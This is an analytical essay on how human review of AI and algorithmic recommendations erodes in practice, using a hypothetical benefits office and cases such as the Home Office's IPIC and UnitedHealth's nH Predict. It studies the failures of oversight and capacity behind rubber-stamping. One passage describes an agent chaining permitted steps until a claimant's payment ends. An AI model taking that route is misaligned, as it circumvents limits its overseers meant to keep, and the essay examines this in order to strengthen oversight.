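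Even excellent advice does not give the adviser a right to be obeyed. Stephen Darwall argues this against Raz with the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her instructions. The client may be unwise to ignore them, but he does not have to answer to her for it. An agency that disciplines its officers for overriding a tool has therefore turned the tool's advice into an order.

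### Open delegation, delegation by default and delegation in practice

An institution can let a system settle cases in three ways.

| Form | How the system comes to settle the case | If the reviewer does nothing | What the file records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open delegation | A rule provides that the system decides | The system's decision takes effect | A decision by the system |
| Delegation by default | Nobody stops the recommendation in time | The recommendation takes effect | No objection |
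| Delegation in practice | The reviewer approves without examining the case | The case waits | A decision by a human |

Open delegation often covers only some of the cases. Xu describes the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which automatically screens in reports of maltreatment if their risk scores exceed certain thresholds. For the other reports, a social worker sees the score and decides. Where the law permits such a rule, the public can read it, criticise it and ask for its repeal. Adopting it also obliges someone to consider, at least once, whether the system is good enough to follow.

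Delegation by default resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him later at a cost. That cost determines which mistakes get corrected. Suppose reversing a suspension takes €100 in staff time. An office that considers only its own budget will reverse mistakes that would cost it more than €100 and leave smaller ones, even when it knows about them. A family wrongly deprived of €60 would not get it back. If the officer had to approve the suspension first, she could prevent the same mistake with a click.

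An office can come to delegate decisions without anyone choosing to, even when its rules require a person to approve every claim and its files show that a person decided each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, can ask for further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the recommendation. Otherwise, approval may become ceremonial.

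Frequent agreement with advice does not alone prove that the decision has been delegated. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which a principal who knows enough to overrule her subordinate lets him have his way in small matters to protect his initiative. A reviewer might likewise notice a trivial error in the advice and let it pass. She has still used her authority, although the file would show the same approval if she had not read the advice.

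### What a single scale of autonomy hides

Engineers often rank automated systems on a scale that runs from full human control to full automation. For the benefits office, the scale might have six levels:

1. The officer works without the system.
2. The system lists the possible actions.
3. The system recommends one action.
4. The system acts once the officer approves.
5. The system acts unless the officer objects in time.
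6. The system acts without asking.

Open delegation belongs at level 6 and delegation by default at level 5. Delegation in practice has no fixed level, because the scale describes formal permissions, and real authority can change while those permissions stay the same. The benefits office is officially at level 4, but for the 88% of claims that nobody examines, the outcomes would be the same at level 6.

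A single level of automation also combines steps that an office can automate separately. Suppose that in one office, software selects the claims for investigation and officers do everything else by hand. In another, officers select the claims, investigate them and decide, and software cancels the payments on their list. Someone might call both offices half automated, but only the first lets software determine whose affairs come under scrutiny. Officers there may never see the claims it passes over. A more useful description would give separate levels for data, prediction, recommendation, decision and execution.

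Even five levels leave out some powers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to an action and lists permission to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate. An officer may have the power to reject any single suspension but not to stop the system when it is suspending everyone with a particular surname.

### Agents and permissions

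The scale assumes one identifiable action to approve, but AI agents act in repeated steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The study defines an agent's autonomy as the degree to which it can decide on and execute actions independently.

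An office that uses such an agent grants it permissions in advance and lets it choose the steps within them. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this authority as four sets of rights: to access data, to draw inferences, to use tools and to take actions. Conventional access control covers only access to data, so the other rights need controls that operate when the agent acts.

Suppose the benefits office lets an agent request documents, set deadlines, mark files as incomplete and close inactive files, but forbids it to suspend a claim. The agent asks a claimant to send a payslip by Friday. She is in hospital and does not reply. The agent marks her file as incomplete and, a week later, closes it as inactive. The payment system pays only on open files, so her housing support stops. Each act was within the agent's permissions, and an officer might have approved any one of them on its own, but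 nobody considered whether she should lose her housing support.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is mainly about much larger dangers, but its account of delegation applies here. Letting a system act directly removes a chance to review its actions first, and it can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences. The system may also have more technical access than it is authorised to use, so an assessment has to cover both what it is permitted to do and what it can cause. In the benefits office, the ban on suspensions might exist only in a policy document while the agent's account can still cancel payments. Blocking that access would not be enough, because closing a file also ends the payment. To keep the decision with its officers, the office would have to define the forbidden act by its result and require an officer's decision before any series of steps that ends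 a payment.

Making the agent ask for approval more often would catch some of these sequences but would also give the officers more to review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the management term "span of control", the limit on how much one manager can supervise, to this problem. The paper considers it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It also borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from raising a concern. In AI delegation, for example, an agent might similarly close a batch of files on another agent's instruction without questioning it.

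### Delegation as a number between 0 and 1

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that organisations treat delegation as a matter of degree. If w is the weight given to the AI, then

action taken = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation.

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. The weight w ranges from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it delegates fully. The weight changes as evidence about the AI's reliability accumulates, and Dixon wants it to depend mainly on outside validation and the risks involved, not on the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, this adaptive weight scored better on Dixon's measure of good governance than five simpler policies when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the quality stayed poor, a simpler policy that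 moved quickly back to the reference recommendation did better. Dixon also tested the method by replaying historical market data.

The formula suits investment. If the AI recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares, the reference is 40%, and w is 0.25, then the fund holds 45%. But a benefits office cannot carry out a quarter of a suspension. It could withhold a quarter of the money, but that is a different action with its own consequences, and the claimant's landlord may still evict them. Averaging can fail even for amounts of money. Halving a bail of $7,500 does not help a defendant who cannot pay $3,750. The benefits office could instead follow the AI in a random quarter of its claims. This would produce the right average, but the office could not give claimants in that quarter a reason for their treatment.

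Averaging probabilities works better. If the system's score is 0.82, the officer's estimate is 0.40 and the two have equal weight, the average is 0.61. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the office pays. But the weight represents how much the system's evidence counts, which makes the system a theoretical authority, like the doctor. The weight does not show who may adopt the result, halt its execution or reopen the case. Two offices could use the same weight even if only one lets its officers stop a payment from being cancelled.

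Unlike Dixon's weight, the benefits office's 0.88 is a share of claims, and in each of those claims the system's recommendation settled the whole outcome. Dixon's weight can regulate how strongly an AI influences a quantity that the organisation can divide. Someone still has to choose the reference process, the measure of risk and the degree of caution that determine w, and w does not represent that person's authority.

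## Why people who may overrule a recommendation stop doing so

The reviewers in the benefits office have time to examine about 12% of the claims properly. For those claims, a lack of information doesn't explain why they would approve a bad recommendation. Even with the whole file in front of her and the power to change "suspend" to "pay", a reviewer may overrule the system less often each month. Some possible causes lie in how people learn and form judgements, and others in what their employer rewards or penalises.

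### Learning that the system is usually right

A reviewer who begins by checking everything soon finds that the system is nearly always right. If it errs in 5% of its recommendations and she checks 20 of them thoroughly, she has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding no mistake. If it errs in only 1%, the chance is 82%. After 20 checks without a mistake, she therefore has little evidence of which error rate is correct, but she does have a sensible reason to check less.

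Once the reviewer checks less, she also collects less evidence about the system. A wrongful suspension looks like any other suspension in her records, and she learns of her mistake only if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the result. If a software update later raises the error rate to 20%, her trust will still be based on those first 20 claims.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For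 very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers had simulated the system, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the effect.

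*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether people would notice if a system they trusted got worse. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

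The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong by then, so they agreed with it on 42% of those sounds, though they would have made some of these mistakes without it. Their average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, six of the 48 reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked whether it had changed.

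Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, similarly conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. The participants in the heart-sound trial had some excuse, since the researchers supplied the 96% figure and ten sounds gave them little experience to weigh against it. An officer who reads a supplier's accuracy figure on her first day is in a similar position.

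### Seeing the answer first

People who see an answer before they have formed their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has just read "suspend" may take a gap in the claimant's bank statements as a sign of concealment. If she had read "pay", she might have thought a page was missing. If anchoring were the main problem, asking the reviewer to commit to her own answer before she sees the recommendation should help.

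The heart-sound trial also tested this idea. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half heard the recording and classified it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the second group to catch more of the AI's errors. Overall it did no better, and on the last ten sounds it did worse, with 52% correct, compared with 65% for the first group.

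One possible reason is that participants in the second group lost confidence in their first classifications over the 40 sounds, as the AI contradicted them more and more often, although the accuracy of those classifications did not decline significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Writing down an answer first keeps a person from anchoring on the advice while she forms that answer, but she may still give it up when an apparently better judge disagrees.

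Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. On the first ten sounds, the participants did worse than the AI alone, with 81% accuracy against its 90%. On the remaining 30, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unassisted classifications.

The trial is weaker evidence about experienced professionals than "48 physicians" suggests, because 18 participants were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers did find, however, that experience made no difference to the results. Participants could not examine the patient or look at other clinical information. The AI's accuracy also collapsed within one session, in the same order for everyone. On the last ten sounds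 the AI failed completely and the pictures were mismatched, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. The finding that participants who judged first did worse comes from these ten sounds. It is a reason to test that arrangement before relying on it, but an officer who can telephone the employer might hold on to her own view more firmly than the participants did.

### Blame for departing from advice

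A reviewer who recognizes that a recommendation is wrong may still follow it if overruling it could get her into trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this possibility in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, advice changes what a person believes, as in the usual account, but it also sets a reference point, and a mistake made against the advice is worse for the person than the same mistake made in agreement with it.

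If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the benefits office's threshold for suspending a claim is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Now suppose the system recommends "suspend", the officer pays anyway, and the claimant turns out to have undeclared earnings. Let D be the extra cost of this to the officer, such as an audit or an uncomfortable meeting with her manager. When the advice is "suspend", her own threshold becomes

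C(wrongful action) / (C(wrongful action) + C(missed case) + D)

If D is 3, this is 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 0.5. She will now suspend claims that the office would want her to pay.

Suppose that, for the claimant with the score of 82%, the letter about another person of the same name is weaker evidence than before, only three times as likely to turn up if the claimant is honest as if she is not. It then lowers the odds of undeclared earnings from about 4.6 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The office would want the officer to pay, because 60% is below its threshold of 80%. But the officer suspends, even though she has understood the letter correctly, because 60% is above her own threshold of 50%. Before she pays against the advice, she needs evidence four times as strong as the office's threshold requires.

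McLaughlin and Spiess's main result is that the human underuses her private information, meaning what only she knows. In their artificial example, the human and the algorithm each get one number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. Their formulas imply that if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the human alone is wrong 25% of the time, as is the algorithm alone. If she learns whether the algorithm's number is above one half and combines this with her own number in the best way, the error rate falls to 12.5%. But if she minds mistakes against the advice, in either direction, so much that she never risks one, her decisions repeat the recommendations and the error rate returns to 25%.

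Blame matters most in hard cases. An officer who is certain that the wages belong to someone else runs no risk of a mistake, so the extra blame for a mistake made against the advice does not affect her. If she could easily be wrong either way, her main consideration may become whether she is following the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. They also show that a designer who expects people to follow "suspend" too readily should generally have the system recommend it less often than would be best if mistakes made against the advice were no worse for them than other mistakes. The system could also give no recommendation when it is unsure.

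The extra penalty for wrongly overruling a recommendation could come from an institution. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, and that a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the assessment was favourable. Such penalties often apply to only one kind of error. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

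But the effect can occur without any threat of punishment, even if no one else ever hears of the case. Under prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice, people judge results against a reference point and mind losses more than they value equal gains. If the recommended action is the reference point, an officer who wrongly overrules it sees the result as a loss. If she counts such losses double, her threshold falls from 0.8 to 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67.

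The model shows the effects of such a penalty but doesn't estimate its size. The rise in lenient bail in Kentucky is consistent with the model. An office that disciplines officers for mistakes made against the advice but forgives those made with it has good reason to expect its officers to hold back what they know.

Following AI advice too closely may also reduce the diversity of opinions in a group and worsen its decisions, as Fügener and colleagues (2021) show in earlier work that McLaughlin and Spiess discuss. If all five reviewers in the benefits office lean towards the same recommendation, a colleague's second opinion is less likely to reveal a mistake.

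### Unequal paperwork

An office can discourage overrides without blaming anyone, by making agreement quicker. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its description of them in *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, immigration bail conditions and applications by EU nationals to stay in the country.

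According to Asian Lite (2024), which reported on the training manuals, an official who agrees clicks "accept" and confirms that the case is up to date on other Home Office systems. Explaining an override may take only a few minutes longer. But while officials are blamed only if they turn out to be wrong, the explanation takes just as long when they are plainly right, so it can discourage overrides even in easy cases. Because the period for changing an acceptance is shorter, an official who accepts in haste and later has second thoughts may be too late to change it.

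The Home Office declined to comment when asked whether the design favoured acceptance. It stressed that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh it on its individual merits. It also calls IPIC a rules-based workflow tool that suggests the next case or action to consider. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that a "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions to produce a recommendation. Such a system may be much simpler than the benefits office's statistical model, but unequal paperwork would affect the users of both in the same way.

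The documents are good evidence of how the Home Office designed the procedure, but they do not show how many recommendations officials reject, or how many more they would reject if both choices took the same effort. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason only when they departed from the advice, and they still departed from it in about half of the cases, though a two-word reason was enough. There is also a respectable argument for asking for reasons, since a written explanation helps a supervisor to spot favouritism and an engineer to find a faulty rule. When an official accepts a recommendation without explanation, the supervisor and the engineer have no such help, even if the official had excellent reasons.

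Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the group's August 2025 complaint to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which deals with electronic monitoring. UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI* covers a later report by another campaign organisation, the Open Rights Group, that also names IPIC. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions and said it plans to publish updated evaluations of its tools.

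### Targets that reward agreement

Managers can also treat agreement with a recommendation as good performance. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The American insurer UnitedHealth bought its developer, naviHealth, in 2020. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which claimed that internal documents showed that clinical employees had a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the program projected.

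For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who thought a patient needed two more days could not grant them without missing the goal. If it applied to the average over many patients, she could grant them only by shortening other stays. Either way, she could do little to change the total amount of care based on what she knew about a patient, even if the rules gave her the final judgement.

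A target of this kind would also make the program look accurate. If employees end patients' stays close to the projected day, the projections will match the records, even for patients who went home too early. Anyone who later trained or tested the model on these records would be measuring how closely the staff had followed its projections.

UnitedHealth disputes that the program decides anything. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, says that staff do not use the tool to make coverage determinations. The spokesperson describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow the federal government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. Even if this accurately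 describes the formal rules, it does not settle what staff could do in practice, because a performance target can make an estimate binding even when it is officially only a guide. Whether that happened at naviHealth depends on what the target was, how managers enforced it and how often employees departed from the projections.

In 2023, the families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public health insurance system for older people, sued UnitedHealth. They allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that in February 2025 the court allowed some of their claims to proceed.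 The March 2026 order required UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge granted the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories.

The plaintiffs want to represent other members in a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until 14 September 2026 to disclose expert evidence in support (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth may raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), and the court had not ruled on whether the central allegations were true.

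### Loss of skill

The causes so far can all affect an officer who is able to judge a claim, but over time she may lose that ability. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, which leaves the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most. An officer who no longer reads routine payslips sees only the unusual ones, which are the hardest to judge without practice.

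Officers lose skill partly because they follow the system, and this loss also makes deference more reasonable. In the earlier example, a hurried officer who was wrong on 20% of claims was right in 40 of her 230 daily disagreements with the system, or 17%. If her error rate rises to 30%, she disagrees with the system on 320 claims a day and is right on 35, or 11%.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The studies behind this claim measure different things. Some report weaker critical thinking or less vigilance among people who use AI over a sustained period. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models, a task quite different from checking a benefit claim. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied experienced software developers who supervised coding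 agents. These developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that experts take shortcuts, but not that they have lost skill, since experts with undiminished skill may take shortcuts too.

Evidence from medicine is closer to Bainbridge's concern. Schlicker and colleagues cite a multicentre observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on the risk that specialists lose skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI. An observational study cannot rule out every other explanation for a decline, such as a change in patients or workload. The heart-sound trial was much too short to test for loss of skill, and unassisted accuracy did not fall, but the trial suggests that people can lose confidence in a skill they still have.

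Two further steps in Mitchell and colleagues' argument are plausible but less well supported. The first is that newcomers who learn a job with an AI system may never acquire the skills needed to supervise it. A benefits office might not notice this until the officers who remember the old procedure retire. Whether this happens depends on whether the office still gives its staff cases to work through themselves. The second is that developers may train later systems on the approvals of inattentive users, which would make those systems worse. This depends on whether the developer treats an approval as proof that the answer was correct.

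### Officials who ignore advice, and the conditions for drift

People also often disregard advice, as the Kentucky judges did. Caseworkers in the employment pilot largely ignored their tool, and before June 2017 ICE officers overrode well over half of their tool's recommendations to release someone. In the heart-sound trial, participants still rejected more than half of the AI's answers once every answer was wrong.

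Doctors do not always use a tool that works. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* describes a device for detecting heart conditions in primary care. Doctors who used it as intended found these conditions faster and more often, though they may have differed from those who did not use it. Low uptake and difficulties in fitting the device into their work limited its effect. The low uptake is evidence against the idea that professionals accept whatever a machine offers them, but it concerns whether doctors used the device, not whether they overruled it.

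These cases differ from the benefits office in ways that help explain the results. A judge or a doctor usually has information of their own, and a doctor can ignore the new stethoscope and carry on with the old one. The reviewers in the benefits office cannot finish a claim without responding to the recommendation. People are also more likely to resist advice that conflicts with what they already believe or want, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. The ICE officers who so often rejected "release" overrode almost none of the recommendations to detain. That fits selective adherence, but it also fits the unequal blame in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, since the public is more likely to hear about a mistaken release than a mistaken detention.

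Officials are therefore most likely to stop overruling recommendations when they must respond to one in every case, the system is usually right, and they seldom learn of its mistakes. Extra work or blame for disagreeing makes this more likely, as does the fatigue of approving many cases in a row. An official is much better placed to keep overruling bad advice if she has her own source of facts, can reject the advice without extra work or blame, and regularly learns how her cases turned out. The evidence that officials stop gradually is weaker than the evidence for these causes, because the experiments observed people over a few dozen cases rather than years in a job.

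Drift may also affect only one kind of recommendation. Suppose the benefits office's managers ask about every overpayment but hear about wrongful suspensions only when a claimant appeals. Its reviewers might keep changing "pay" to "suspend" whenever they have doubts, but gradually stop changing "suspend" to "pay".

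## What volume and time limits do to human review

Even a reviewer who trusts her own judgement, keeps her skills and faces no blame for an override needs time to read the file. The five reviewers in the benefits office have a combined 1,800 minutes a day to approve 1,000 claims, or 1.8 minutes per claim. A proper review might take 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to compare the claimant's declaration with the employer's return and sometimes call the employer.

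### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the requirement for genuine review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a period, and L is the reviewer time one case takes at the required depth. C, the review capacity, is the reviewer time available in the same period. In the benefits office, V × L is 1,000 cases a day × 15 minutes, or 15,000 minutes a day, which is more than eight times C. The office would need 42 reviewers to meet the condition.

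Five reviewers with a combined 1,800 minutes a day can properly review 120 claims at 15 minutes each, or 12% of the day's 1,000 claims. On average, those 120 will include 6 of the system's 50 daily errors. If a proper review detects 80% of errors, the reviewers will catch about 5 a day and miss about 45.

Now suppose the number of claims doubles and the office hires nobody.

| | 1,000 claims a day | 2,000 claims a day |
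|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the system | 50 | 100 |
| Claims properly reviewed | 120 | 120 |
| Errors caught | About 5 | About 5 |
| Errors missed | About 45 | About 95 |
| Corrections per 1,000 claims | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The reviewers work as hard and catch as many errors as before, but more than twice as many get past them. The office may not notice because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors it detects. A manager who tracks corrections per 1,000 claims will see the figure halve and may conclude that the system has improved.

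Naito divides L into triage, which means identifying the kind of statement and the standard that applies to it, judgment of the content, and response, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. If correcting a wrong recommendation takes another 30 minutes of letters and file notes, the benefits office's reviewers get through about 111 claims a day instead of 120. A reviewer who is behind therefore has a small reason to hope she finds no errors.

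### Spreading the time or concentrating it

The office could also give every claim its 1.8 minutes. Whether this catches more errors than 15 minutes on 120 claims depends on how quickly a reviewer finds an error once she opens the file. Let d(t) be the chance that t minutes of review detect an error that is there. Reviewers who spend t minutes on each claim they open can open 1,800 / t claims, and 5% of those contain an error, so

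errors caught per day = 0.05 × (1,800 / t) × d(t) = 90 × d(t) / t

for any t from 1.8 to 15 minutes. The office catches most errors at the t that gives the highest detection rate per minute. The three curves below are assumptions, not measurements, and all of them reach 80% at 15 minutes.

| Assumed curve | Detection after 1.8 minutes | Caught with 1.8 minutes on all 1,000 claims | Caught with 15 minutes on 120 claims |
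|---|---|---|---|
| The first minutes are the most useful (detection grows with the square root of time) | 28% | About 14 | About 5 |
| Every minute is equally useful | 10% | About 5 | About 5 |
| Nothing can be found until the reviewer has read the file, which takes 5 minutes | 0% | 0 | About 5 |

Real errors probably follow a mixture of these curves. A reviewer can spot a payslip in someone else's name within seconds, but a forged tenancy agreement may look perfect until she calls the landlord. An office that gives each case little time will catch the first kind of error but rarely the second. If it then counts the errors it has caught, nearly all will be ones that take seconds to spot, and it may decide that 1.8 minutes is enough.

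On the third curve, if reviewers spread their time across all 1,000 approvals, every one gets only nominal review, meaning review that is recorded as done but could not have changed the outcome. If they concentrate their time, 120 approvals get real review and 880 get nominal review, and a claimant cannot tell from her letter which kind she received.

Reviewing every claim briefly does not solve the problem of growth, even on the first curve, which is the most favourable to this approach. At 2,000 claims a day, reviewers have 0.9 minutes for each. They catch about 20 errors instead of 14, but they miss 80 instead of 36.

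Patent offices provide some evidence of how people work with less time per case. Examiners who are promoted may get fewer hours for each application, although the applications are no easier. According to research that Naito cites, they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. No AI system was advising them, so automation bias cannot explain the change. A promotion can also alter an examiner's pay and independence, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to time, but one would expect an examiner's work to improve with experience.

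Hurried examiners moved towards granting patents, which takes less work than refusing them. To refuse a patent, an examiner has to find an earlier invention and explain why it matters, but she can grant one because she found nothing. In the benefits office, the outcome that takes less work is the one the system recommends.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Better software makes the reviewers' job harder in one respect, because rarer errors are easier to miss. In psychological studies of visual search, people look for a target in an image, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss the target more often when it seldom appears, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. People who almost always find nothing tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report something. Naito expects the same of people who check AI output. But reading a benefits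 file is not much like scanning an X-ray, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

A second cause would affect even a reviewer whose attention never slipped. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, each proper review has a 4% chance of catching an error, so the office needs an average of 25 reviews, or a little over six hours, to catch one. If a software update cuts the error rate to 1%, it needs 125 reviews, or 31 hours, which is more than all five reviewers together work in a day. Each review takes as long as before but is only a fifth as likely to catch an error. A manager with a tight budget would start to ask whether the reviewers could do something more useful, and the reviewers might wonder too. Bastani and Cachon, in an analysis Naito draws on, find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

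The claimants are still better off. At a 1% error rate, the system makes 10 errors a day and the reviewers miss about 9 of them, down from 45. But the reviewers now contribute less, and an office that describes them as its main safeguard is crediting them with an improvement that came from the software.

For total errors to fall, the error rate also has to fall by a larger factor than the volume of decisions grows. Naito imagines a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easy to write, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though each decision is more reliable.

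### When the caseload keeps growing

Hiring more reviewers may help an understaffed office only temporarily. Naito's main result is that if the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity, the load eventually exceeds the institution's review capacity, however much spare capacity it starts with.

The simplest case is an institution that adds no capacity at all. If s is its initial capacity divided by its initial load and g is the annual growth of the load, it reaches its limit after

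ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years.

An institution with twice the review capacity it needs, and a load growing 30% a year, reaches its limit in ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years. Doubling the capacity again adds only another 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones the limit by only 11.4 years. If the institution instead hired enough reviewers to add a tenth of its original capacity every year, it would last about 3.9 years rather than 2.6.

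Slower growth makes much more difference. At 15% a year instead of 30%, the institution with double capacity would keep up for about five years without hiring. Naito uses this contrast to argue for caps on intake, though caps raise questions about who has to wait.

The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, but it is harder to establish whether any real institution fits it. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to institutions where anyone may submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Submissions to some of these show signs of rapid growth. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month's figures are not enough to establish a growth rate. Naito also cites a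 finding that researchers who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, but treats this as a one-time increase rather than a yearly one.

The evidence that each case takes longer to review is weaker still. In Naito's simulation, institutions that relied on hiring and training alone ran out of capacity in year five in the median run. The simulation assumed that L would grow by 10% to 40% a year, but no direct evidence supports that range.

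A hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis falls outside the argument because it controls the caseload that determines its volume. The benefits office is somewhere in between. Anyone in need can apply, but each household makes one claim, and the number of households does not grow by 30% a year. L is more likely to cause trouble there, since a claimant with a chatbot can answer a one-page query with twelve pages.

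### Urgency is a separate problem

A large caseload and a short deadline both leave a reviewer with too little time, but they need different remedies. A proper review takes 15 minutes of work, but that work may be spread over three days because the employer has to find the payslip and ring back. More reviewers would let the office handle more claims at once, but the employer would still take just as long to ring back. If the payment run is tonight, the reviewer will have to decide without the call.

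Where there is no deadline, overload causes delay. If the benefits office properly reviewed every claim, it would finish 120 a day and add 880 to the backlog. After 20 working days the backlog would be 17,600 claims, and a new claimant would wait about seven months for a decision. Similar but milder delays occur at the European Patent Office. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications there, which found that examination took longer when the office had been busier at the time of filing.

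When decisions have a deadline, cases cannot wait in a queue indefinitely, so the institution needs a rule for those not reviewed in time. Suppose the system recommends 100 suspensions on the day of a payment run, 10 of them are wrong, and the reviewers have time for 12. Of the 88 they do not reach, about 79 are right and 9 are wrong. If unreviewed recommendations take effect, about 9 households wrongly lose their money, whereas if they lapse, about 79 overpayments continue for another month.

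Choosing between these defaults involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold, but the office now makes the choice for all the unexamined claims at once. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the 9 wrongful suspensions are about as bad as 35 missed overpayments, and it is better to let the recommendations take effect. If it is nine times as bad, the two defaults are equally bad, and if it is worse than that, the recommendations should lapse. As with the threshold, the software's supplier may have chosen the default without anyone at the office noticing.

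Some deadlines depend on outside events, such as a spreading fire or an incoming missile, but an office chooses the date of its monthly payment run. If the office says its reviewers had no time to check, it is usually fair to ask why the run could not wait a few days.

### Cigna and the price of a denial

The best-documented case of very fast review involved no such urgency. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents from the American health insurer Cigna that described a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The process applies after the patient has had a test or treatment. Software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code and flags combinations that are not on Cigna's approved list. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, then signs the denial.

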